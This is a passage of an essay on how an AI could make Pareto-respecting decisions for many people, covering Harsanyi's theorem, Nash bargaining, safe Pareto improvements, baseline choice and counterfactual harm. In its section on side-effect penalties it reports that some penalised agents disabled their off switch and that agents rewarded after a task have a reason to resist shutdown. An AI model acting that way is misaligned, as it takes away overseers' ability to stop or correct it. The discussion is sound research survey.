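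Asking only for approximate Pareto improvements wouldn't obviously avoid the need to weigh people. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a social ranking that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum of people's utilities.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, X and Y tie at 11. If Maya's weight is 2 and Tom's is 1, X wins with 21 against 12 for each of the others. If the weights are swapped, Y wins. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) describe Harsanyi's result as a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum, and the ordinary, equal-weight sum requires another assumption.

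The usual candidate is impartiality. *Measure of Morality* (2025) calls a social ranking impartial if shuffling a list of utilities among people makes no difference, so that (10, 1) ranks level with (1, 10). But on Tom's larger scale, Y is (1, 100), and its mirror image, (100, 1), is neither X nor any other available option. Impartiality therefore has the intended effect only if someone has already decided how Tom's units compare with Maya's.

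One could try to settle the matter by convention. Relative utilitarianism scores each person's worst available outcome as 0 and their best as 1, then adds everyone's scores. Under this rule, X and Y each score 1.1 and Z scores 0.8, whatever scale Tom started with. Karni and Weymark (2024) give a set of axioms for the rule and maintain that these establish equal weights even for a single set of preferences, contrary to some earlier claims.

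But the convention has odd effects. Suppose a fourth option W appears, which gives Maya nothing and Tom 100. Tom's best outcome is now 100, so his gain of 10 from Y counts as 0.1 instead of 1. X scores 1.01, W scores 1, Z scores 0.44 and Y scores 0.2. The AI picks X, and Tom has lost an even chance of Y because a much better option for him became available, even though the AI didn't choose it. The rule also gives the same influence to someone choosing between two flavours of ice cream as to someone whose life is at stake, since each person's best outcome counts as 1 and their worst as 0.

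Another reply is that the weights don't compare people's well-being. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) argues that Harsanyi's weights are best understood as dimensional constants, like the constant in physics that converts the stretch of a spring into a force. On this view, Tom's weight converts units of his well-being into units of social value, and if we measure his well-being in smaller units, his weight changes to compensate. The formula doesn't require a unit of Tom's well-being to be larger or smaller than a unit of Maya's.

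This may well be right about the theorem, but it doesn't help an AI much in choosing among X, Y and Z. Someone still has to supply the constants, which determine how large a loss to Tom a given gain to Maya can justify. The AI would have avoided interpersonal comparison in the strict sense while still doing the aggregation that the Pareto requirement was meant to make unnecessary.

### Two ways out of the theorem

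An AI might leave some options unranked. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem that allows both people and society to do this. If the population is finite and all the Pareto conditions hold, the social ranking is still additive, but the quantities added need not be ordinary numbers, so some pairs of options can be left unranked.

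The bare Pareto relation is an extreme case, since it ranks one option above another only when the first comes out ahead under every possible set of positive weights. A less extreme ranking considers a narrower range of weights. Suppose people can agree only that a unit of Maya's gain counts for between two-thirds and one and a half times as much as a unit of Tom's. Every weighting in that range puts both X and Y above Z, but some put X above Y and others put Y above X. This rough comparison rules out one of the three options, while the Pareto relation ruled out none. The AI still needs another way to choose between X and Y.

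The second escape is to reject expected utility for the social ranking. The best-known reason is a 1967 criticism by the economist Peter Diamond, part of what *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the "enormous discussions" that Harsanyi's theorem set off. If X and Y are equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving Maya her 10. Many people think the toss is fairer because it gives Tom a chance.

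*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post that applies the theorem to the design of a friendly AI, takes the opposite view. It finds no way to justify giving up the axioms, and concludes that anyone who wants to add a term for equality to the AI's goals should drop the term instead. That seems too quick, because the intuition about the coin is at least as strong as the intuition behind the axiom, and it concerns fairness between people, which is the subject at hand.

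Still, the preference for tossing creates a problem. Suppose the coin lands in Maya's favour. The AI is now about to bring about X for certain, but it prefers a toss to that, so it has a reason to toss again. To avoid this, it must consider that Tom has already had his chance, which means ranking histories as well as outcomes.

### Nash bargaining

Nash's approach, published in 1950, starts from a different question. He asked what two rational parties would agree on, given the outcomes open to them and a disagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. He assumed that they can agree on lotteries, and required four things of the solution:

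1. *Efficiency.* The parties don't settle for an outcome if another would be better for one and no worse for the other.
2. *Symmetry.* If the problem looks the same from both sides, they do equally well.
3. *Independence of scale.* Changing the zero or the units of either party's utility makes no difference to what they agree on.
4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the outcome they would choose remains available, removing other outcomes makes no difference.

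Only one rule satisfies all four. With d₁ and d₂ for the utilities at the disagreement point, the parties choose the outcome that makes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible. For Maya and Tom, starting from (0, 0) and with lotteries allowed, this is the coin toss between X and Y, with a product of 30.25. The fourth condition is the one that relative utilitarianism failed when the arrival of W, which the AI didn't choose, broke the tie between X and Y.

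The solution depends heavily on what each party would have without an agreement. Suppose two parties divide 100 units, and each values units in proportion to their number. If each would have 10 without an agreement, they split the remaining 80 equally and both end with 50. If the first would have 40 and the second 10, they split the remaining 50 equally and end with 65 and 35. Each extra unit the first party would have without an agreement raises its final share by half a unit and lowers the second party's share by the same amount.

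The result also depends on how people value resources. If both parties start from zero and the second values its share by the square root, so that it needs four times as many units to be twice as satisfied, the Nash solution gives the first party about 67 units and the second 33. Drexler's hopes depended on people whose desires level off as they grow richer, but a Nash bargain would tend to give them less than people who always want more.

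The rule avoids comparing people's units, but the outcome it selects also maximises a weighted sum, with each person's weight equal to one divided by their gain. If Tom's numbers all grow tenfold, so does his gain, and his weight falls to a tenth of what it was. The weights that Harsanyi's theorem left open come from the disagreement point and the range of available outcomes, that is, from what each party can fall back on and what each could hope for. Whether those are good grounds for deciding how much someone gets is a moral question outside the scope of the four axioms.

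The theory also treats the disagreement point as fixed, a practical difficulty that Nash discussed in 1953. Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that what happens outside a negotiation often depends on what happened inside it. If someone threatens you during a business meeting, for example, you may go to the police instead of going home. Critch argues that a disagreement point only means much when something protects it, such as a home, a border or a custom against threats.

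### The random dictator

The bargaining rule that davidad attached to his call for fair Pareto improvements appears in *A list of core AI safety problems*, which proposes to accept differing models and specifications from all stakeholders and to search for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy". Under that policy, a lottery picks one person, who decides everything. The lottery is hypothetical and serves as the disagreement point, so each person's fallback in the bargain is what they would expect from it.

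If X, Y and Z are the only options, Maya would dictate X and Tom would dictate Y, so each expects 5.5 from the draw. This rules out Z. It also leaves them nothing to bargain over, because no available outcome or lottery is better for both of them than the draw. Bargaining becomes useful only if there is a compromise that both prefer to the draw, such as an option that gives them 7 each, which the rule would then choose.

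The draw is fair because it gives each person the same chance. If a third person joins whose tastes are exactly Tom's, the expected result changes from 5.5 each for Maya and Tom to 4 for Maya and 7 for each of the others. So the rule does weigh people, by counting each of them equally. That is a modest value judgment, and it doesn't require anybody to compare Maya's units with Tom's.

The danger is that a dictator might choose to harm others. Suppose another option, H, gives Maya 11 and Tom −1,000, perhaps because Maya's sect wants heretics to suffer and Tom is one. As dictator, Maya would now choose H, so the draw is worth 6 to her and −495 to Tom. The Nash solution from that point is X. Tom's share falls from 5.5 to 1, although nobody carries out H or holds the draw. A commenter under davidad's list made this objection in general terms. In a population of billions, the chance of drawing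 a fanatic may be tiny, but a clever AI would be so good at hurting people that a small group of fanatics could dominate the negotiation.

In 2024 davidad clarified that the dictator wouldn't be free to dictate everything. The dictator would only choose among Pareto improvements, with "no superintelligence" as the baseline. H would leave Tom worse off than if nobody had built a superintelligence, so Maya can't choose it, and the disagreement point returns to (5.5, 5.5). (The critic replied that some people's preferences about others might leave the dictator with no improvements to choose from, which is a separate problem.)

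The clarified rule has two reference points, a baseline that limits the dictator and a disagreement point that the limited dictatorship generates. In the 100-unit example, suppose the baseline is 40 for the first party and 10 for the second. If the draw picks the first party, it takes 90 and leaves the second with 10. If the draw picks the second, it takes 60 and leaves the first with 40. On average they get 65 and 35, which is the Nash division from that baseline. The equal chances divide the gains equally but preserve the original 30-unit gap.

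### Safe Pareto improvements

All of these bargains require the parties to know roughly what would happen if they made no deal. Often they don't know, or they disagree. Two countries close to war may both expect to win, and then neither will accept a division the other thinks reasonable.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) suggests a way to make both sides better off without working out what would have happened otherwise. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can either send the army to demand the desert or hold back. If both commissions demand it, the countries go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. The parliaments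 have no idea what the commissions will do.

They can, however, change the instructions. Each parliament tells its commission not to use the army and to make demands only by sending the country's leader. If both leaders turn up, nobody gets hurt and each country receives 1, but the parliaments instruct the commissions to treat that result as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as the old one and presumably play it the same way, so the same side backs down in the same circumstances. Where there would have been a war, the two leaders turn up in a desert instead. Neither country is worse off, whatever the commissions would have done.

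A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties play or bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In this case, the guarantee assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to comparisons between games more broadly. Because the improvement doesn't change who wins, the parties don't need a theory of who deserves to win. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives this as a main reason for wanting AI systems to use such improvements, since even advanced AIs might fail to agree on what is fair.

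This is encouraging for a Pareto requirement, but a game may have several safe improvements, and the parties may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a variant in which Aliceland peacefully gets the desert when both leaders turn up. This is also better than war for both countries, but only Aliceland prefers it to the first version. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It is the same problem Maya and Tom had, with war in place of (0, 0).

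They observe that a party can still benefit by going along with whichever safe improvement the other side demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for a way to concede less. Each party submits a computer program that can read the other party's program before acting. If the programs' demands clash, each announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and if the sets overlap, the programs settle on an efficient outcome from the overlap. In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, neither principal gets anything.

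DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each party does at least as well by using a program that guarantees both sides a minimum payoff. Each party's minimum is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, or roughly what it would get by giving in completely. A party can safely offer this much because an opponent gains nothing by holding out for an offer that is no better than surrender. The guarantee is 1 each in the scheduling game, and it would also be 1 each for Maya and Tom, which is better than nothing but worse for both than Z. The paper also shows that the parties can't always count on more than this minimum.

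The paper makes nontrivial assumptions: the parties choose their programs independently, can inspect each other's code exactly, and don't expect an opponent to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's agenda lists all of these as assumptions to relax or understand better. According to the agenda, one of the paper's algorithms also needs reworking because it makes its fallback offer unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

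In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how much is at stake in the choice between safe improvements by generating 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. When the players could commit to side payments that depend on a symbolic version of the game, safe improvements existed in 46 per cent of the games, compared with 9 per cent without payments. But in 33 per cent of all the games, only one player could gain, and in another 5 per cent, both players preferred the same improvement. That left about 8 per cent in which both could gain but preferred different improvements.

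In these contested games, a player who accepted the other's favourite improvement got on average only 9 per cent of the largest gain they could have had, compared with 62 per cent at the Nash solution. Maya is in a similar position, since she receives 1 out of a possible 10 if Tom gets his favourite. Payments make safe improvements far more common but also harder to agree on, because money lets either player claim more of the gain. This is a favourable case, because Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that both players know what every improvement is worth to each of them. In practice that value depends on private beliefs about how the original game would have gone, and the method was supposed to make those beliefs irrelevant.

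The prospect of a safe improvement may also change the behaviour it is meant to improve. If the parliament of Aliceland knows that the worst outcome is an awkward meeting in the desert, it has less reason to tell its commission to be careful. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He proposes that parties join a safe improvement only with counterparts whose demands are the same as they would have been if the other side had not joined. Bobbesia would have to know what Aliceland would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place to check this.

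## Worse off than what: the choice of baseline

Bobbesia's difficulty is general, because we often compare an AI's plan with a situation that never happens. The case of Maya and Tom included a baseline. For a real AI, someone has to choose the baseline, and that choice can determine whether the rule permits the plan.

### One worker, five baselines

Suppose an AI system's plan would leave a worker with 33 units of income. She has 30 today. In a future without superintelligence, ordinary economic growth would raise her income to 36. But other developers are about to deploy their own systems, and if this one were not used, her income would fall to 20. An equal share of the gains from AI would give her 45.

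| Baseline | Her income there | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The present | 30 | Better off by 3 |
| The future without superintelligence | 36 | Worse off by 3 |
| This system idle while others act | 20 | Better off by 13 |
| The moment before each action | Varies | Depends on the route |
| What she is entitled to, if that is an equal share | 45 | Worse off by 12 |

The moment-before baseline depends on what has already happened when the system acts. If rival systems have already cut her income to 22, an income of 33 counts as a gain of 11. If an earlier stage of the same plan raised it to 40, the stage that lowers it to 33 counts as a loss of 7.

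Her employer and her union could agree on all these forecasts, and on what makes her life go well, and still disagree about whether the plan makes her worse off. Drexler and davidad could disagree in the same way. Drexler compares Paretotopian futures with the current state, so by his baseline she would be better off. She would be worse off by the baseline davidad uses in the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, which is "no superintelligence". His list also calls for worldwide limits on computing power. If these limits stopped every other developer, the 20 would rise to 36, because leaving this system idle would then mean having no superintelligence.

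### What the present protects

If the baseline is the status quo, abolishing slavery is not a Pareto improvement. The enslaved people gain their freedom, but the slaveholders lose what they had treated as property. An AI bound by the exact requirement could end slavery only by compensating the slaveholders. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

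Monopolies are a milder case. Suppose one firm controls the only method of making a medicine and sells the medicine for fifty times what it costs to make. An AI that publishes a second method helps every patient but wipes out the firm's profits. If the baseline is the present, the AI must either withhold the method or fully replace the shareholders' lost income. In this case the rule favours whoever already has an advantage when the AI is switched on, even though it seemed neutral.

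Using the future without superintelligence as the baseline doesn't remove the problem. If slavery would have continued in that future, abolition still makes the slaveholders worse off. If a revolt would have ended slavery in ten years, they lose only those ten years of it. The AI therefore needs a political forecast to know what it may do.

This baseline also creates some odd losers, even when the AI cures a cancer, which looked earlier like a plain case of someone gaining and nobody losing. Suppose that without the AI, the patient would have died and left her house to her nephew. The cure leaves him no worse off than he is now, but worse off than he would have been in the future without superintelligence, where he inherits the house.

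Because people age, the choice of baseline matters for everybody. If the baseline is today's health held constant, an AI that does nothing will break the rule, because most people will be frailer in thirty years. A future in which people grow old and die is a more natural baseline, but it makes very risky changes look attractive. Nick Bostrom develops this thought in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing the building of superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

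As a rough illustration, suppose a person has 40 years left, and a good outcome with superintelligence would give them 1,000. If a bad outcome kills everyone immediately, the gamble raises this person's expected years of life as long as the chance of a bad outcome is below 96 per cent (1 − 40/1,000). For a child with 80 years left, the limit is 92 per cent. A Pareto requirement applied to people's prospects must hold for the child too, so the limit is 92 per cent, which is still very high. Someone who cares about grandchildren not yet born, or who would value the nine-hundredth year less than the next one, would accept much less risk. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive, and under many of his assumptions the best course includes a short pause before full deployment.

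### Buchanan's defence of starting from here

The best-known defence of the status quo as a baseline comes from James Buchanan, an American economist who won the Nobel prize in 1986 for applying economics to political decisions. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) and elsewhere, he does not argue that existing holdings are just. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No standard of a good society stands above people's own judgments, so the only real evidence that a change is an improvement is that the people it affects agree to it.
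2. People can reach agreement only from where they are now. The present distribution of rights is the starting point because it exists, whatever its history.
3. A reformer who wants to start from a fairer division must first impose that division on people who have not agreed to it, and then has only the reformer's own opinion that things have improved.

Buchanan accepts that the first contract out of anarchy might resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in return for keeping a little more than they need to survive. He also thinks the strong may agree to give up some of their advantages if they expect the existing order to collapse. A slaveholder who fears a revolt, for example, has less to lose from abolition than one who expects to keep his present wealth.

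Much of this is persuasive for governments and companies negotiating over what an AI should do, since any of them can walk away. davidad had a similar practical reason for wanting Pareto improvements, which was that the stakeholders have to be willing to work together. But the argument works less well as a rule for the AI itself. A superintelligent system might be able to free every slave in a country within a week without the slaveholders' cooperation. The claim that change has to start with their agreement would then be false in practice, and the argument would depend on its first step. The enslaved people never agreed to the status quo either, and a unanimity rule lets them veto only changes to it.

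The economist Warren Samuels pressed a similar point against Buchanan in the early 1970s, using a court case about trees. Red cedars in Virginia carried a fungus that did not harm them but ruined nearby apple orchards, and the state ordered cedar owners to cut their trees down. Samuels argued that the state could not avoid choosing between the two groups, because doing nothing would have sacrificed the orchards. Buchanan replied that the legislature should have looked for a deal that both groups would accept, such as having the apple growers pay for the cedars. Such a deal might well have been possible, but it would have made the apple growers pay to stop the damage, and the two sides disagreed about whether they should have to. An AI that does nothing because the filter always permits inaction is in the same position as a legislature that leaves the cedars standing.

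### Entitlements instead

The philosopher David Gauthier shares Buchanan's interest in bargaining but rejects his starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he imagines masters who find whips and guards expensive and offer to free their slaves in exchange for continued service. Everyone gains compared with the present. But once the coercion ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because only the threat of force had made the bargain look good. Gauthier concludes that people will voluntarily keep a bargain only if it starts from a position free of the effects of coercion.

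He defines that position with a proviso that people may not improve their own situation by worsening someone else's. Worsening someone's situation means leaving them with less than they would have had if the other person had been absent. A village that dumps waste into a river and kills the fish downstream must therefore compensate for the damage before bargaining starts. The slaves would have been better off if their masters had been absent, so the masters cannot count what they took from the slaves as part of their baseline.

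Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) judges holdings by their history instead. People are entitled to what they acquired justly or received from someone who was entitled to it, and past theft calls for rectification. Nozick adds that taking an unowned thing must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. The owner of the only waterhole in a desert therefore may not charge whatever he likes. A researcher who synthesises a new drug may, because nobody would otherwise have it.

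An AI company could say the same about its cures and its factories. The worker might then have no claim to any of the gains, let alone the equal share that would bring her to 45. She might answer that the researcher is a doubtful comparison, because the company's models learned from text written by millions of people, including her. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected more generally that Nozick's test is too easy to pass, because it compares private ownership only with no ownership and ignores alternatives such as joint ownership. Nozick concedes that the choice of baseline needs more work than he gives it.

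An entitlement baseline needs a theory of justice, and the theories disagree. It can also make the Pareto test redundant. Suppose two people have 90 units to divide, and each is entitled to an equal share. Only a division of 45 each leaves both at least as well off as the baseline, so choosing the baseline already decides the outcome. With a very low baseline, such as 1 unit each, nearly every division passes and the requirement gives people very little protection. Choosing a baseline between these extremes means deciding how much protection each person deserves.

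### Threats

In "Coercion" (1969), Nozick describes a slave owner who beats a slave every morning. The owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does an extra task. The slave gains by accepting if the baseline is the normal course of events, but the proposal is a threat if the baseline is what the owner ought to do, which is not to beat anyone. Nozick suggests that when the two baselines give different answers, we should use the one that the person receiving the proposal would prefer, which for the slave is the one without beatings.

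Anyone who can influence the baseline can exploit this. Suppose a company tells the worker, who has 30 today, that it will release a system that leaves her with 10 unless she accepts a contract worth 25. If the baseline is what will happen without the contract, signing makes her 15 better off, and an AI under a Pareto requirement could draw up the contract. The company could also do this without making a threat, by running one system that destroys her trade and another that offers her a job. The second system makes her better off than she would be if it did nothing.

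A critic in the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems* observes that the future without superintelligence can have the same effect even if nobody makes a threat. If that future would be bad for everyone, an AI can leave some people in a very bad state and still satisfy the rule.

One defence is to fix the baseline before anyone has a reason to tamper with it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this in a scheme that prices an AI agent's actions much as an insurer would. Each action has a "safe default", the least committing action that would still serve the same intention. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so an operator who dislikes the price cannot switch to a more favourable default afterwards. For the worker, this would mean recording her 30 units before the company made its announcement. That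 wouldn't help if the company had ruined her trade a year earlier. After twenty years of growth, 30 units might also be a poor standard for judging how an AI had treated her.

### Sushi, vases and an open door

Researchers who wanted AI agents to avoid side effects ran into the same choice. They had agents in mind that learn by reinforcement, meaning that they try actions and adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. A robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to mention vases. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

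total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets how much the difference matters.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small grid worlds. The simplest was the starting state. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner while the agent walked to a goal square. The agent could reach the goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But eating sushi is irreversible, so under two of the three measures of distance from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the diner from eating it. An AI that has to keep everyone at their present level would have similar reasons to interfere in ordinary life, for instance by stopping someone from opening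 a better bakery across the street from an old one.

The second baseline was the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. This stopped the interference, since the diner eats the sushi in that world too. But it caused a different problem when the agent was rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so under most of the penalties, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to return the world to its baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

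A Pareto requirement counts only losses, so it gives an AI no reason to undo a rescue merely because the rescue changed something. For the same reason, the agent in the experiments did not offset its effects under some of the penalties that counted only losses. But in another test with the do-nothing baseline, penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable its off switch, while penalties on every change did not. Disabling the switch presumably closed off no options and so incurred no penalty. And if a rescue leaves a third party worse off, the AI again has a reason to offset it. The AI that saved the rich aunt would have a continuing reason to get her house to the nephew.

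The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for each change, and the new state then becomes the starting point, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Agents with this baseline behaved well with both the sushi and the vase. But Krakovna and colleagues noticed that it can leave harmful actions unpenalized. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is compared with that crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

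Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommended against it in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their example is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. In the same way, an AI whose first deployment put the worker's income on a downward path would be penalized for the decline once and then have no reason to prevent it.

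They returned to running the baseline from the start, and proposed to prevent offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found this unsatisfying, partly because an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing a task has a reason to resist shutdown. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and that the field needed a new baseline.

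Their discussion contains a worse problem for a Pareto requirement. Many real environments are chaotic, so that a small action soon makes the world different from the do-nothing world in countless ways. A heavily penalised agent then does nothing, and a lightly penalised one may cause real damage. Consider what this means for people. An AI that cures malaria also changes who is on which road at what time. Within a few years, somebody will die in an accident that would not have happened without the AI. Judged by results, that person is worse off than in the future without superintelligence, and so the exact filter forbids curing malaria, along with nearly everything else. (People whom these changes bring into existence have no place in that future at all.)

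The natural solution is to judge by people's prospects, since the cure need not raise anyone's chance of an accident. But for some purposes we want to know what would have happened to a particular person. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a visitor who has a one-in-ten chance of knocking over a vase. We want the agent to leave the visitor alone if the visitor would knock it over, and to avoid breaking the vase itself if the visitor would not. That requires comparing what happens with what would have happened given the same luck. A simulation can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues could not see how to make the comparison outside a simulation.

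Davidad's plan penalizes the AI for diverging from a world where no powerful AI acts. A related side effect is that the AI has a reason to control irrelevant events so that they follow the predicted course. To address this, he proposes leaving the AI deeply uncertain about what people would have done, so that the safest way to stay close to that unknown course is to leave people alone. In 2023 he agreed with a commenter that some of the mathematics this required was unfinished.

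Later work has refined these choices more than settled them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, to avoid penalising one action several times. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that penalties of this kind work only in fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require an agent to observe the whole state of its environment.

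Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, keep the do-nothing baseline and add a second one. An agent that does worse than no agent at all is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot breaks a vase. So they also consider the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world that jumps between random arrangements. How catastrophic an agent is depends on how far it lowers value from the first level towards the second, which is roughly how much of what people have built it undoes. A similar measure would help a Pareto filter, which forbids a lost customer and a lost life alike. But Marklund and colleagues measure value by the preferences of a single designer, not separately for each person. And if rival AI systems are part of the environment, the worker has 20 in the world without this agent.

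### Harm compared with a default

Other researchers have tried to define harm itself. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments therefore have an 80 per cent survival rate. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10 per cent of patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody.

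They define the harm to a person as

max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

averaged over what might have happened if the agent had taken a default action instead. U is how good the outcome is for that person. An action passes the Pareto filter, judged by results, exactly when this quantity is zero for everyone. Treatment 1 passes. Treatment 2 fails when judged by results, although every patient has a better chance of survival with it than without it.

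The formula works for any default, but somebody has to supply one. If Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides not to, she fails to benefit him but doesn't harm him. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, withholding them harms him. Alice physically does the same thing in both cases, but the default differs because Bob has a right to the clubs only in the second. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing defaults. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a similar example of a customer who doesn't tip. This seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that people can trace disagreements about harm to different defaults.

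Beckers and colleagues use a level of well-being as the default, whereas Richens and colleagues use an action. The difference matters when a doctor follows the standard guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor by definition caused no harm, which Beckers and colleagues find plainly wrong. The problem would be worse with AI, because a company whose system had become the industry standard would never count as harming anyone by running it in the standard way.

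People can also disagree about which alternatives to consider. In another of their examples, a self-driving car with eight seconds to avoid a collision steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured him more severely. Bob compares it with a third option, in which the car alerts him and he swerves around the obstacle. Similarly, the developer compares its plan with doing nothing, but the worker could compare it with another plan the developer might have chosen, which would have left her with 40.

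The developer's defence, that she would have had only 20 if its system had stood idle, resembles a case that Richens and colleagues discuss. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, but Alice has surely harmed him. They reach this verdict by ignoring Alice's effect on Eve. Eve did not rob Bob, so they ask how he would have fared if Alice had not robbed him either. In another of their cases, Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him painlessly. This has the same causal structure as a lesser theft that prevents a bigger one, but Alice shoots Bob in order to stop Eve from torturing him, so ignoring her effect on Eve would misjudge her. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single measure gives the right answer in both cases.

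Comparing the developer to the merciful shooter rather than the thief has some force if the other developers would have gone ahead regardless and the plan really does reduce the harm to the worker. But suppose there are ten developers, and each can truthfully say that the worker would have only 20 if its own system stood idle. All ten pass the test, yet she is three units worse off than if none of them had built anything. Gauthier's question about what someone would have had in one's absence has the same ambiguity, because the answer depends on whether we remove one developer or all ten. If the developers are racing because they expect each other to race, each has also helped to create the outcome of 20 that it cites in its defence.

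A moving baseline causes a different problem for rules that accept some losses. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest still have the latent disease.
- Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with an extremely drug-resistant form.
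- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form, which is still worse than the latent disease.

Suppose doctors switch treatments whenever a patient is at least as likely to do better as to do worse. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than without treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the doctors switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of the patients then do worse than they would have without treatment.

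The exact Pareto filter would have blocked the first switch, because it leaves at least a third of the patients worse off. A series of changes that all pass the exact filter can't leave anyone worse off than at the start. Under the approximate reading, an AI could make a series of changes, each leaving most people better off than the one before, and still leave most people worse off than when it began. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes. This rules out such cycles, but it aggregates across patients, so one patient's recovery can make up for another's decline.

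More recent work takes the comparison as given and improves the measurement. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles more than two possible actions and estimates the proportion of people who would do worse under an action that is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an observer can use an AI's behaviour to bound how much harm the AI expects a decision to cause. Once somebody has chosen a baseline, these bounds could help to check whether an AI is applying it honestly.

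### A person working alone

The baseline is much easier to choose for a narrow tool. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that shorten a list of options for a person to choose from, as a map does with routes. Suppose only the best of three routes is any use to Alice. On her own, she picks it 90 per cent of the time and otherwise mistakes the second-best route for it. If the map shows her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly. A tool with rather different preferences from hers can also help her in this way, so long as it removes the options she would choose by mistake.

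Song and colleagues say that such a tool achieves uplift if every type of user does better on average with it than when choosing alone:

E[uᵢ(with the tool)] > E[uᵢ(alone)] for every type i.

This is the strong form of a Pareto improvement, judged by prospects. They contrast it with maximising the total benefit to all users, which never requires randomness. In some cases, though, a tool can achieve uplift only by including some randomness in its shortlists. This is probably because a fixed list always leaves out the same people's favourites, while a varying list includes everyone's some of the time.

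A system that improves decisions on average can still make some of them worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) examines this problem for experts, such as doctors, who choose a diagnosis from a list that a system has narrowed down. The system causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong when using the list. The user sets a limit on how often this may happen on average, and under certain assumptions past records are enough to keep the system within that limit.

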